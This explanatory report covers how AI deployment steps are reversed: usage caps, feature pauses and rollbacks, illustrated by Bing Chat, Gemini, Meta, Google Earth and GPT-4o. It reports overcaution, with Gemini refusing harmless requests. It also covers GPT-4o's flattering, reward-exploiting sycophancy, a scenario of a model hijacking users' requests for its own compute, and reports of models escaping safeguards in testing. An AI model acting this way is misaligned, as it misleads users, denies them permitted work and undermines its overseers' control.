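# Which AI deployment steps can be undone, and how rollbacks after incidents have worked

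## What undoing a deployment step involves

Companies that build large AI models mostly run them on their own servers. When a person asks a chatbot a question, the text goes to the company's data centre, and only the model's reply comes back. Other businesses' software sends requests to the same servers and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Nobody outside the company has a copy of the model, so the company can change, limit or withdraw it for everyone at once. This control let Microsoft cut the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, Google pause Gemini's pictures of people in 2024, and OpenAI return GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, to an earlier version in 2025.

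How much of a deployment step a company can undo depends on more than how quickly it can roll back the change. A rollback can take effect within hours, but by then people have read the system's replies, some have acted on them, and others have arranged their work around the feature being removed.

Each deployment step extends an AI system to more people, uses, features, partners or places. The provider, the company that runs the model, may open a chatbot that ten thousand testers have tried to a million people from a waiting list, or raise each user's daily limit from fifty messages to two hundred. It may add a feature, such as drawing pictures, or replace the model behind the chat window with a new version. It may take on a partner, such as a bank that builds the model into its customer service. Or it may publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, so that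 anyone can download them and run a copy.

Raising a usage limit can have serious consequences, even though it seems the mildest of these steps because the model doesn't change. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a company, after a long period of safe use, raises the number of prompts customers may send per hour. Some users have been running the model in a loop, as an agent that pursues a goal over many steps. The old limit stopped these loops a few minutes into each hour, but the new one lets them keep running. Startups sell agents to the general public, and journalists find that an opposition group has used some of them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers. This slows the agents but doesn't undo any damage the campaign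 has already done to the government.

### Stopping, restoring and repairing

"Undo" can mean three things here, and a provider may manage one of them without the others.

Undoing a deployment step can mean preventing anyone else from encountering the faulty behaviour. A feature pause does this by switching off one function while the rest of the product keeps running. A usage cap, which limits how much or how long a person may use the system, does it when the fault appears only in heavy use. Either measure may leave the product in a state it has never been in before, in which case the provider has stopped the harm without restoring an earlier version.

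Undoing a deployment step can also mean a rollback, which restores a previous version or setting. This works only if the provider has kept that version in running order and the version was sound. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power for a task of its own. The company shuts it down and does not replace it with an earlier model until it has found out whether the earlier models could do the same. In a further scenario, the provider has changed nothing, but the weights of another company's model leak, and people use that model to write attacks that defeat filters that had held for six months. The provider's settings are the same as before the leak, so a rollback has no safer setting to restore.

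Finally, "undo" can mean repairing harm that has already happened, such as by correcting decisions people based on false answers, retrieving private data, or compensating those who lost money. Most of this work happens outside the provider's servers and requires cooperation from people the provider does not employ and may not be able to find.

O'Brien and colleagues borrow a related division from computer security, between containment, remediation and recovery, which only partly matches the three meanings above. If someone has used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, disabling the account contains the incident as long as the design has gone no further. If the person has already circulated it, containment has failed, though restricting access to a short list of approved users may still prevent the next incident. Remediation means changing the model so that it no longer produces such designs,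 which takes time because the developer must also test whether the repair has caused new faults. Recovery mainly concerns the service, and involves deciding whether to bring the model back, telling customers and reviewing what went wrong. They recommend refunds or service credits for customers, but say that best practice on remedies is unclear for people who use products built on the model. Repair in the full sense is the least developed part of their scheme, and a document about what developers can do with their own systems probably could not have developed it much further.

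### Older accounts of correctable decisions

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, described the general problem as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to say what they should change. By the time the harms are clear, change is slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car, whose design would have been simple to change in 1908, when nobody could have foreseen the problems of air pollution and leaded petrol. Change becomes hard because the technology becomes entrenched. Other technologies develop around it, so changing it means changing many of them too.

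Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that they can easily correct, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not expect to solve this problem. He considered a decision highly corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes, in the words Croy quotes, "only small costs which can be eliminated quickly and at little expense". A provider that can easily switch off a model but monitors it poorly meets at most half of that standard. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draw attention to another of his terms, the control cost, which is the cost of applying the remedy to a mistaken decision, as distinct from the cost of the mistake itself. Withdrawing a model can be very expensive if thousands of businesses run on it, or cheap if hardly anyone relies on it, regardless of how much damage it has done.

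Croy thinks that Collingridge's advice undermines itself. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on it, and that depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. But Collingridge had denied that anyone can predict such things early on. In 1908 nobody could have priced the monitoring of exhaust fumes, because nobody foresaw that they would be a problem. Trying to preserve what economists call option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, doesn't help. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and choosing the ones worth having requires a forecast. Croy argues instead that prediction is possible to varying degrees, and that where knowledge is scarce a developer should make sure that at least some of the paths under development are easy to correct. This seems right, but it is less comfortable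 than Collingridge's version, since it makes the value of a good switch depend on a guess about what will go wrong.

*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". Reversibility comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. The degree depends on how long the effects last, the cost of revoking the action, and whether something else can replace what was lost. Whether a replacement is good enough depends on what people value. A firm that uses a model to sort invoices loses nothing if another model sorts them equally well, but someone attached to one model's manner may not accept any substitute, however capable. The same rollback can therefore be complete for some users and restore nothing for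 others.

Verbruggen also measures how revocable an action is by its revoking costs, which vary with time. This applies directly to AI. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because its output had turned toxic, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that stated falsehoods as facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for much other software to depend on it, and they worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models that many applications have built in. By Verbruggen's measure, both releases would have been less revocable a year later, even though the act of withdrawing them would have been the same.

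### The corrections a provider can make

Much of the vocabulary for reversing AI deployments comes from a paper by O'Brien and colleagues, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published on 30 September 2023. They call these measures "deployment corrections" and sort them into five classes, drawing heavily on an earlier list of deployment controls by Shevlane and colleagues.

| Correction | What the provider does | Example |
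|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks certain people or groups, or keeps access only for an approved list | Emergency services keep the model while others lose it |
| Limits on frequency | Caps prompts, calls to other software, the number of users or the number of applications | A maximum number of prompts per hour |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Shortens the text the model can take into account, resets sessions, filters outputs, withdraws customers' right to retrain the model | A filter that stops code resembling malware |
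| Limits on uses | Forbids high-stakes applications, offers narrower versions, cuts the model off from tools | No browsing of the web |
| Shutdown | Takes the model off the market, cuts the power, destroys the model, or bars its return until an independent review | The withdrawal of Galactica |

A provider can combine these, for instance by letting outside auditors keep abilities that it withdraws from the public. The classes do not match common terms exactly. A usage cap may fall under frequency, if it limits prompts per hour, or under features, if it ends a conversation after a set number of turns. Rollback has no row of its own. O'Brien and colleagues discuss it elsewhere, as a fallback for customers who would otherwise be left with nothing, perhaps because they had catastrophic dangers in mind. If a model can help design a pathogen, restricting access is more urgent than returning to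 an earlier version.

They add that the whole list applies only while the developer, or another upstream party, controls access to the model. Once the weights are public or a thief has copied them, the restrictions are largely unenforceable, because each copy runs on a machine the developer does not own.

In a July 2026 account of a model that works alone for long periods, OpenAI said that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer must pair testing before deployment with monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back. Its formal policy is less definite. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, covers the company's legal duties under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, and it describes an incident response plan. Reports may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators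 or the press. Staff assess their severity, response teams contain the incident and look for its root cause, and the company then works on longer-term fixes and reports to the authorities where the law requires it. The part on incidents does not mention caps, pauses or rollbacks by name, and it sets no target for how soon a correction should take effect.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, in August 2026, after models from several laboratories had escaped their safeguards during testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own protections, and includes a part on incident response.

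### Four measures and a formula

To compare one reversal with another, one needs to know more than whether it happened. Four measures cover most of what matters.

Exposure time runs from the start of the faulty step until its reversal takes effect. Precision is how closely the provider can limit the reversal to the faulty behaviour or the affected users. Loss to legitimate users is what the reversal takes away from people who had no part in the problem. Residual harm is the harm that remains or continues after the reversal is complete.

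Less precise restrictions often disrupt more users, but not always. A rule that ends every conversation after three hundred messages applies to everyone, yet it affects very few people because hardly anyone writes that many. A provider also cannot always be as precise as it would like. In the leaked weights scenario, the company considers keeping the model available to approved customers but decides against it because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts.

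Exposure time and residual harm fit into a simple formula for the total harm L of a faulty step:

L = h × (t_detect + t_decide + t_effect) + R

Here h is the harm done per day of exposure, and R is the residual harm. The three times are how many days the provider needs to notice the fault, to decide on a reversal and to make it effective.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider gives its chatbot a feature that summarises shared documents. Errors in the summaries cost users $10,000 a day in spoiled work. On the first morning, the feature also sends a file of private records to strangers, who keep copies, eventually causing $90,000 in damage. The provider takes four days to notice, one to decide and one to switch the feature off, so the total damage is 10,000 × 6 + 90,000, or $150,000. If the provider could switch the feature off instantly, t_effect would fall to zero and the total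 to $140,000. Halving the time to detection as well would reduce the total to $120,000. But no improvement in speed after that first morning could bring it below $90,000, because the strangers already have the file and the switch works only on the provider's servers.

Engineers have made a lot of progress on shutdown switches. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家 about OpenAI's November publication, reports that a central control in the company's internal research systems halts further model output within 35 seconds of a stop order. This figure is for research workloads and may not hold for a public product. It also excludes the time someone needs to notice the fault and decide to act.

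Detection can be slower than expected, even with an automatic alarm. In the scenario of the model that hijacks requests, about 15% of its answers between one and two in the morning are unrelated to the question. Only a tenth of these reach a human reader, because other software consumes the rest. Even if every such reader complains, complaints amount to only 1.5% of all answers. The company has set its automatic shutdown at 3%, so the alarm goes off only when the share of unrelated answers has doubled, roughly an hour later. The decision is quick, because a written plan allows the leader of the night team to order a full shutdown without waking the head of security or the chief executive. Toyota had a simpler version of this arrangement on its production line, where any worker could pull a cord to stop it.

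An hour can matter a great deal. O'Brien and colleagues recall that in 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. A constant h is a simplification for cases like that. A constant R is one too, because in many incidents the lasting damage grows with every day of exposure. If the document feature had leaked a new file each morning, a faster switch would have kept some of the files private. Even then, the formula is right that a faster switch prevents only the harm still to come.

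The formula also leaves out the cost of the reversal, which affects how soon a provider can justify acting. If pausing the document feature costs legitimate users $5,000 a day, and the fault, if real, costs $10,000 a day, then pausing on suspicion is worthwhile on average only if the suspicion is more likely than not to be correct. If the provider can instead block just the faulty kind of summary, at a cost of $500 a day, acting is worthwhile when the suspicion has little more than a one-in-twenty chance of being right. A more precise reversal thus shortens exposure time, because the provider can act on weaker evidence. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend a low threshold for gentle responses such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. They warn against setting all alarm thresholds too low, since staff who see many false alarms stop treating any of them as urgent.

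Collingridge held that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will behave in its surroundings. This is roughly true of t_effect, which a provider can measure in a drill before launch. But h and R depend on who uses the system and what they do with its answers, so estimating them requires the kind of forecast that Croy said was unavoidable.

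## Usage caps and feature pauses at Bing Chat and Gemini

In early February 2023, Microsoft opened a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI language model. More than a million people joined the waiting list in the first 48 hours, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat’s restrictive turn limits* (2023). Microsoft set no limit on the length of conversations at first, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). A few conversations lasted two hours. In some of the long ones, the chatbot used the language of anger, fear or hurt, and reporters soon wrote about them. Prakash (2023), writing in Fortune, mentions an exchange from the Washington Post in which the chatbot described itself as "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist.

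In *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts for testers, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or outside its intended tone. Microsoft suspected that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. It also thought the model tended to copy the tone of users' messages, though it believed this took so much prompting that most people would never see it. Microsoft was considering a tool that would let users clear the conversation. Within days, it required them to clear the conversation after every five questions.

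### How a turn cap works

Shortening conversations makes sense as a remedy because the text given to the model grows with every turn. The model stores nothing between replies, so each time the user sends a message, the chat software gives the model the whole conversation so far, ending with the new message. This text is called the context. Excluding the company's standing instructions and any search results, the context on turn n contains n user messages and n − 1 replies, or 2n − 1 messages in total. That makes nine messages on the fifth turn and 29 on the fifteenth.

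Both of Microsoft's suspected causes get worse as this text grows. With 14 old questions in the context, the model can more easily answer the wrong one. If a user has spent an hour trying to draw out a hostile character, most of what the model reads before its next reply is hostile, including its own earlier replies, which makes another strange answer more likely.

A turn cap limits how long a conversation can get. The provider's servers count the exchanges and stop passing the user's messages to the model when the count reaches the limit. The user then has to open a new session with an empty context, which Bing users did by clicking a broom icon. The company doesn't need to retrain the model or know in advance which conversations will go wrong. Because the model is unchanged, long conversations would still confuse it if the cap were removed.

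### From 5 turns to 30

Microsoft capped Bing Chat at 5 turns per session and 50 per day on Friday 17 February 2023, as OnMSFT reported that day in *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). A turn was a question and its reply. Microsoft told testers that the vast majority of them found what they wanted within 5 turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

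The 1% figure understates how many conversations the new five-turn cap affected. If Microsoft counted questions and replies separately, 50 messages make 25 turns, five times the cap. The figure leaves out conversations of, say, ten turns, which the cap cut in half although they were well short of the 15 questions at which Microsoft had seen trouble. A cap of 14 would have kept conversations below that point. Microsoft may have wanted a wide margin because it was unsure of the causes, or it may have wanted to stop the news stories.

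Many testers asked Microsoft to bring back longer chats. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) describes the capped chatbot as useless for technical work such as coding and formatting text. A user debugging a program needs the chatbot to take account of the code, the error message and the fixes already tried. After the fifth turn, the chatbot lost all of that context and the user had to paste it in again.

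Microsoft loosened the cap slightly on Tuesday 21 February, four days after it began, to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* said the company was restoring the chatbot "very slowly". In the post announcing the change, Microsoft said that a handful of cases had prompted the cap and that its internal testing would not typically have come across such long and intricate sessions. It also promised that ordinary Bing searches, which had nothing to do with the fault, would soon stop counting towards a person's chat limit.

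Over the following weeks, Microsoft raised the limits several more times while changing other parts of the system. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran its advertising and web services, said a new version of the prompt had to come before any increase in turns, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*. Microsoft had reached version 96 of the prompt, which is the set of standing instructions the model reads at the start of each conversation. The company also let users choose between a precise, a balanced and a creative tone. When Microsoft raised the limit to 10 turns on 8 March, its consumer marketing chief, Yusuf Mehdi, said the engineers' progress on quality had given the company confidence to expand testing.

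Microsoft tested the limit of 20 turns over a weekend "to see how things go", as Bing vice president Michael Schechter put it. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* noted that the company could restore the previous limit if it found problems. It didn't have to, and Schechter said afterwards that everything seemed to be working well. The dates of the last few increases come from OnMSFT, Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) and Windows Central.

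| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| By 7 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

A usage cap that is easy to raise can also be changed by mistake. In early March the session limit fell from 8 to 6, and Parakhin had to explain that this was an accidental regression, not a new policy.

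On 13 March Microsoft raised Bing Chat's limit to 15 turns per conversation, the length at which it had first seen trouble, and twelve days later it raised the limit again. From then on, the cap allowed conversations as long as those that had caused the problem. If these conversations went better than before, it was because of the new prompts and tone settings, since the cap now stopped only extremely long ones. Microsoft didn't publish rates of bad replies before and after the changes, so the evidence that they worked is its managers' statements and its repeated raising of the limit.

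The diagnosis doesn't explain the daily limit either. Since every session starts with an empty context, a person's eleventh short conversation of the day should be no more likely to go wrong than the first. The daily limit may have discouraged people who were trying to provoke the chatbot, but it may also have been related to computing capacity. When Microsoft allowed 8 turns, gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* noted that the service still had slowdowns and errors, and suggested this was one reason the daily limit stayed at 100.

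Long sessions are also more expensive to run. Unless the provider stores some of the work between turns, the model rereads the whole conversation at each turn, so over n turns it reads 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n² messages. That is 400 messages for one session of 20 turns, but only 100 in total for four sessions of 5 turns. A company that introduces a cap because of bad replies may therefore have a financial reason to keep it after the replies improve.

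### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to its chatbot, Gemini, at the start of February 2024, using a separate image model called Imagen 2. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that on Wednesday 21 February, people on social media began sharing generated pictures that showed America's Founding Fathers as people of color. According to NBC Los Angeles, a request for a German soldier in 1943 produced a racially diverse group in German uniforms, and a request for a medieval British king produced a similarly diverse set of rulers, including one woman. Elon Musk joined the critics, and on Thursday morning Google announced that it was pausing the generation of images of people.

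To pause a feature, the provider uses software that checks each request before it reaches the image model and refuses those in a blocked class. If the class is pictures of people, the software allows a request for a mountain lake but refuses one for a fisherman on the lake. The provider can define the class with a list of words, a classifier (a smaller model trained to sort text), or an instruction to the chatbot not to pass such requests on. It can also check finished pictures for faces and withhold those that contain them. None of these methods requires a change to the image model, so a pause can begin as quickly as a cap. The difficult part is choosing a class that covers the faulty results without blocking too many acceptable ones.

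Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He named two faults. First, Google had tuned the feature to show people of various ethnicities when a user asked for football players or someone walking a dog, because its users live all over the world. This tuning failed to allow for requests where variety was clearly wrong, such as those that specified a type of person or a historical setting. Second, the model had become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

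The pause stopped the embarrassing pictures, but it also removed a function that had worked as Google intended for ordinary requests, such as a picture of a person walking a dog. It did not fix the excessive refusals. Gemini still refused users who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog", and after 22 February it also refused everyone else who asked for a picture of a person.

A narrower pause, covering only historical scenes, would have left more of the feature in use. It would also have required software that could recognise a historical scene, a task close to the one the tuned model had just failed at. A king on a throne, for example, might belong in a history lesson or a fairy tale. It is much easier to check whether a request involves a person, which may be why Google paused all images of people. Users could still ask Gemini for landscapes and objects or chat in text, and Raghavan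 stressed that the app was separate from Google Search and the company's other products.

### The return six months later

Google had predicted a much shorter pause. On 22 February it promised an improved version "soon". A day later, Raghavan gave no date and said the feature would return only after significant improvement and extensive testing. Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024) reported that on 26 February Demis Hassabis, head of the research division Google DeepMind, told an audience in Barcelona that he hoped to have it back in "the next couple of weeks, few weeks". The Star's *DeepMind chief says Google’s bungled AI faces feature is returning soon* (2024) carried the same forecast. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Google DeepMind CEO pledges Gemini will be back ‘in a few weeks’* (2024) quoted Hassabis describing the fault as a well-intended feature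 that Google had applied "too bluntly", which made a quick repair sound plausible.

Google announced the feature's return on 28 August, 188 days after the pause began and about 26 weeks after Hassabis spoke. The company said in *New in Gemini* that it was replacing Imagen 2 with a new model, Imagen 3, for all Gemini users in all languages. At first, only customers of the paid Advanced, Business and Enterprise versions could make pictures of people, and only in English. Google planned to expand access gradually but gave no dates.

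Google also published restrictions on the new version, which would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, any depictions of minors, or excessively violent, gory or sexual scenes. These rules did not directly address the February complaints, which were about historical accuracy and wrongful refusals. Some were not new in substance, since Raghavan had said that Google tuned the original feature to avoid violent and sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. But Google had repaired the feature and relaunched it in a narrower form, so some uses remained unavailable after the pause officially ended. A teacher, for example, could not get a picture of children in a Victorian classroom.

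### Comparing the cap and the pause

Usage caps and feature pauses differ in exposure time, precision, loss to legitimate users and residual harm, though only slightly on some of these.

| Measure | Bing turn cap, 2023 | Gemini image pause, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure time | A little over a week | About three weeks |
| Precision | Ended every session after 5 turns, whether or not it was going wrong | Refused every picture of a person, whether or not it would have been wrong |
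| Loss to legitimate users | Long working sessions, in full or in part, for several weeks | All pictures of people for six months, and longer for users who did not pay |
| Residual harm | Transcripts already published | Images already published |

Gemini's problem lasted about three weeks, and nearly all of that time passed before it was detected. Complaints spread on Wednesday and the pause came on Thursday morning, so making the decision and carrying it out took about a day together. An instant off switch would have shortened the exposure by a day at most. A tester who asked for a picture of a medieval king before launch could have prevented most of it. Three weeks may be too long an estimate for the excessive refusals, which Raghavan said developed over time, but the pictures themselves resulted from how Google tuned the feature when building it.

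Bing's fault was harder to find in advance. Nobody would find it by asking ten questions, and Microsoft's staff did not usually hold the kind of conversation that brought it out. The company argued that the purpose of a preview with a limited group was to find such unusual cases. That is a fair reason to run a preview, but a weaker one for opening it with no limit on conversation length. Microsoft could have started with a 20-turn limit and watched what happened between the tenth and twentieth turns, which is roughly what it did in March, after the bad publicity.

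Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat was more precise than Google's Gemini pause, even though Microsoft set the cap lower than it needed to, given its own diagnosis. The cap still allowed five turns in every conversation, which was all most people needed, while the pause removed the whole function for everyone who used it. Neither company tried to separate good requests from bad ones within the part of the service it restricted.

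### Why the number moved in days and the feature took months

The cap kept conversations to lengths at which the chatbot was known to work. Microsoft could raise it slightly, check the results, and lower it again if they were bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 sessions a day reach a sixth turn, and that one in 20,000 replies on that turn is seriously wrong. Raising the cap from 5 turns to 6 then produces about five bad replies a day. Staff can read all five and, if necessary, restore the old limit the next morning. If the results are good, they have evidence from 100,000 real conversations for raising the cap to 8.

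Google could not restore Gemini's feature by gradually allowing longer chats, as Microsoft did when it allowed a sixth turn in Bing Chat. Gemini's picture of German soldiers came from a simple request without a long build-up, so no small amount of use was known to be safe. Google could have let one user in a hundred back in, but those users would have received the same faulty pictures and posted them online just as quickly, so it had to repair the feature first. While the feature was off, ordinary use could not show whether a repair had worked, so Google had to test the repair itself. In August, it said it had improved its evaluation sets, which are collections of test requests, and its red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

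Google's repair was also larger than Microsoft's. Microsoft rewrote a prompt, which takes hours or days and is easy to reverse. Google changed the image model, which can introduce new failures, so it had to retest everything, including requests the old model had handled well.

This doesn't fully account for the six months. The faults Raghavan named were in the tuning, which Google might have corrected in Imagen 2 without waiting for Imagen 3. Hassabis's forecast suggests that the company at first expected a repair on that scale. Perhaps the retuned model failed its tests, or Google decided that fixing a feature it was about to replace wasn't worth the effort. Google also had more to lose from a second failure than Microsoft did, because Bing's testers had joined a preview and expected faults, while people had publicly ridiculed Gemini, a finished product, for its pictures. A company in that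 position will probably want stronger evidence before restoring a feature than it wanted before launching it, and that evidence takes longer to gather.

People who depend on a paused feature have reason to put little trust in the provider's estimate of when it will return. Hassabis was as well placed as anyone to make such an estimate, and he was wrong by about five months.

### Two features switched off in July 2026

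More recent pauses have come much sooner after launch. On 7 July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator for its Meta AI app, Instagram and WhatsApp. Users could type @ and the name of any public Instagram account to generate a new image from that account's pictures. The feature covered all adults' public accounts unless they opted out, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta scraps AI Muse Image feature that scraped Instagram accounts*. The talent agency CAA, whose clients include Beyoncé and Dua Lipa, objected on 8 July. Meta at first defended the feature. The next day, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out.

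At 3:45 p.m. on 10 July, about 77 hours after the launch, Meta added a note to its original announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), saying that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. The rest of Muse Image kept running, including the ready-made prompts, Instagram effects and tools for editing one's own photos.

Meta's correction was the most precise of those described here because of how the company had built the product. Naming someone else's account was a separate way to give the model a picture, so Meta could remove that option without sorting requests by their content. Google had no similarly simple way to separate its good pictures of people from its bad ones.

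Detection took about a day because CAA complained almost immediately, but Meta was slower to decide, defending the feature for another two days before changing its mind. Improving the model would not have resolved the objection, which was to using people's pictures without their consent. CAA had asked Meta to make the feature opt-in. Meta instead removed it and said nothing about bringing it back, so this was closer to a removal than a pause. PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers* (2026) noted that Meta did not disclose how many images people had made with the feature or how many accounts they had drawn on. Without those figures, outsiders cannot estimate the residual harm.

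Google's case was faster still. On 30 July, Horowitz (2026) announced in *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth* that anyone using Google Earth in a web browser could zoom in on a place, type a description and get an altered picture of it. Horowitz, the product manager, had teachers and architects in mind, and suggested using the feature to picture Pompeii restored or a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo. Google released it worldwide on the first day, without a waiting list or a trial with a smaller group.

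People who use satellite images to check the news raised the alarm, including open-source investigators, media-literacy experts and journalists, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked the tool for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and it refused none of these requests. Reporters for NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) easily made images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol complex under water.

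Google took the feature down a day after launch. In a notice added to the launch post and reproduced in The Map Room's *Google Earth Goes Nano Bananas* (2026), the company acknowledged that geospatial professionals had put the tool to good use, but said that people were also sharing screenshots that appeared to break its rules. It said it was "rolling back this feature" while it worked on stronger guardrails, and gave no date for a return. This was a feature pause, since the rest of Google Earth kept running. For a feature only a day old, a pause is little different from a rollback, because switching it off returned the product to its previous state and almost nobody had had time to build the tool into their work.

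The pause was quick and complete, but it removed only part of the danger. As van Ess had pointed out, forgers could already make such pictures by putting a screenshot of Google Earth into a separate image generator. That method was slower, but it still worked after the pause. Jake Godin, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told NPR that during the war with Iran, Iranian media had shown false pictures of damage to an American base in Bahrain, apparently made from Google Earth images with Google's own AI. Godin worried that the new tool would make such forgeries faster to produce and more common.

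## Returning GPT-4o to an earlier version

Microsoft's cap and Google's pauses restricted how people could use a model without changing the model itself. In April 2025, OpenAI instead returned GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, to an earlier version. The model had become too agreeable, and this affected conversations about business plans, medication and religion alike, so OpenAI could not fix it by switching off one feature.

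The fault was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to give people the answer that will please them, even when it is false or bad for them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) traces this to training in which a model learns to exploit quirks in the people who judge its answers, rather than to improve the answers. Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, a model may acknowledge why a user believes something, but the facts in its answer should not depend on how the user phrased the question. For example, if a tenant asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit, and the lease clearly allows it, the model can break the news gently, but it would be sycophantic to say the landlord may not keep it because the tenant is angry.

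### How separate improvements added up to flattery

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to the training separately, then combines them into one model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. When the signals favor different answers, the weight OpenAI has given each signal determines which answer scores highest overall.

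The April update combined several changes, including to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, with invented scores, suppose that under the old training an honest answer about a weak business plan scores 10 points more than a flattering one. Three proposed changes each reduce that lead by 4 points. An engineer who tests any one change alone finds the honest answer still ahead by 6. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 2, and the training starts to push the model towards it.

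Thumbs-up ratings favour flattery partly because people give them so early. A user told that a business plan is brilliant can press the button at once, but may need a year to find out that it wasn't. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison, in his own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used these ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years.

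OpenAI did not publish a measurement of how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler diagnosis in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the teams who examined the update found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

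### Why the checks passed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a new model on prepared sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. But the A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal. A model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well on all three measures.

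An average over all users can also hide serious harm to a few. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a later OpenAI analysis in which 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, too few to noticeably affect the average rating even if the new version was dangerous for all of them.

OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the company used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company "hadn't run the right tests". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI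 was working on its own when it released the update.

Some OpenAI employees had also felt that the new model was slightly off. They had talked to it in what the company calls "vibe checks", which experienced staff do before each launch. OpenAI says it chose to rely on the favourable test results over these subjective impressions.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning about the update, which staff called HH. Users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to it daily than to the other candidates. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says only that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could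 be true if the Slack discussion was not a formal part of the testing, but then the testing had no good way to record what staff already knew.

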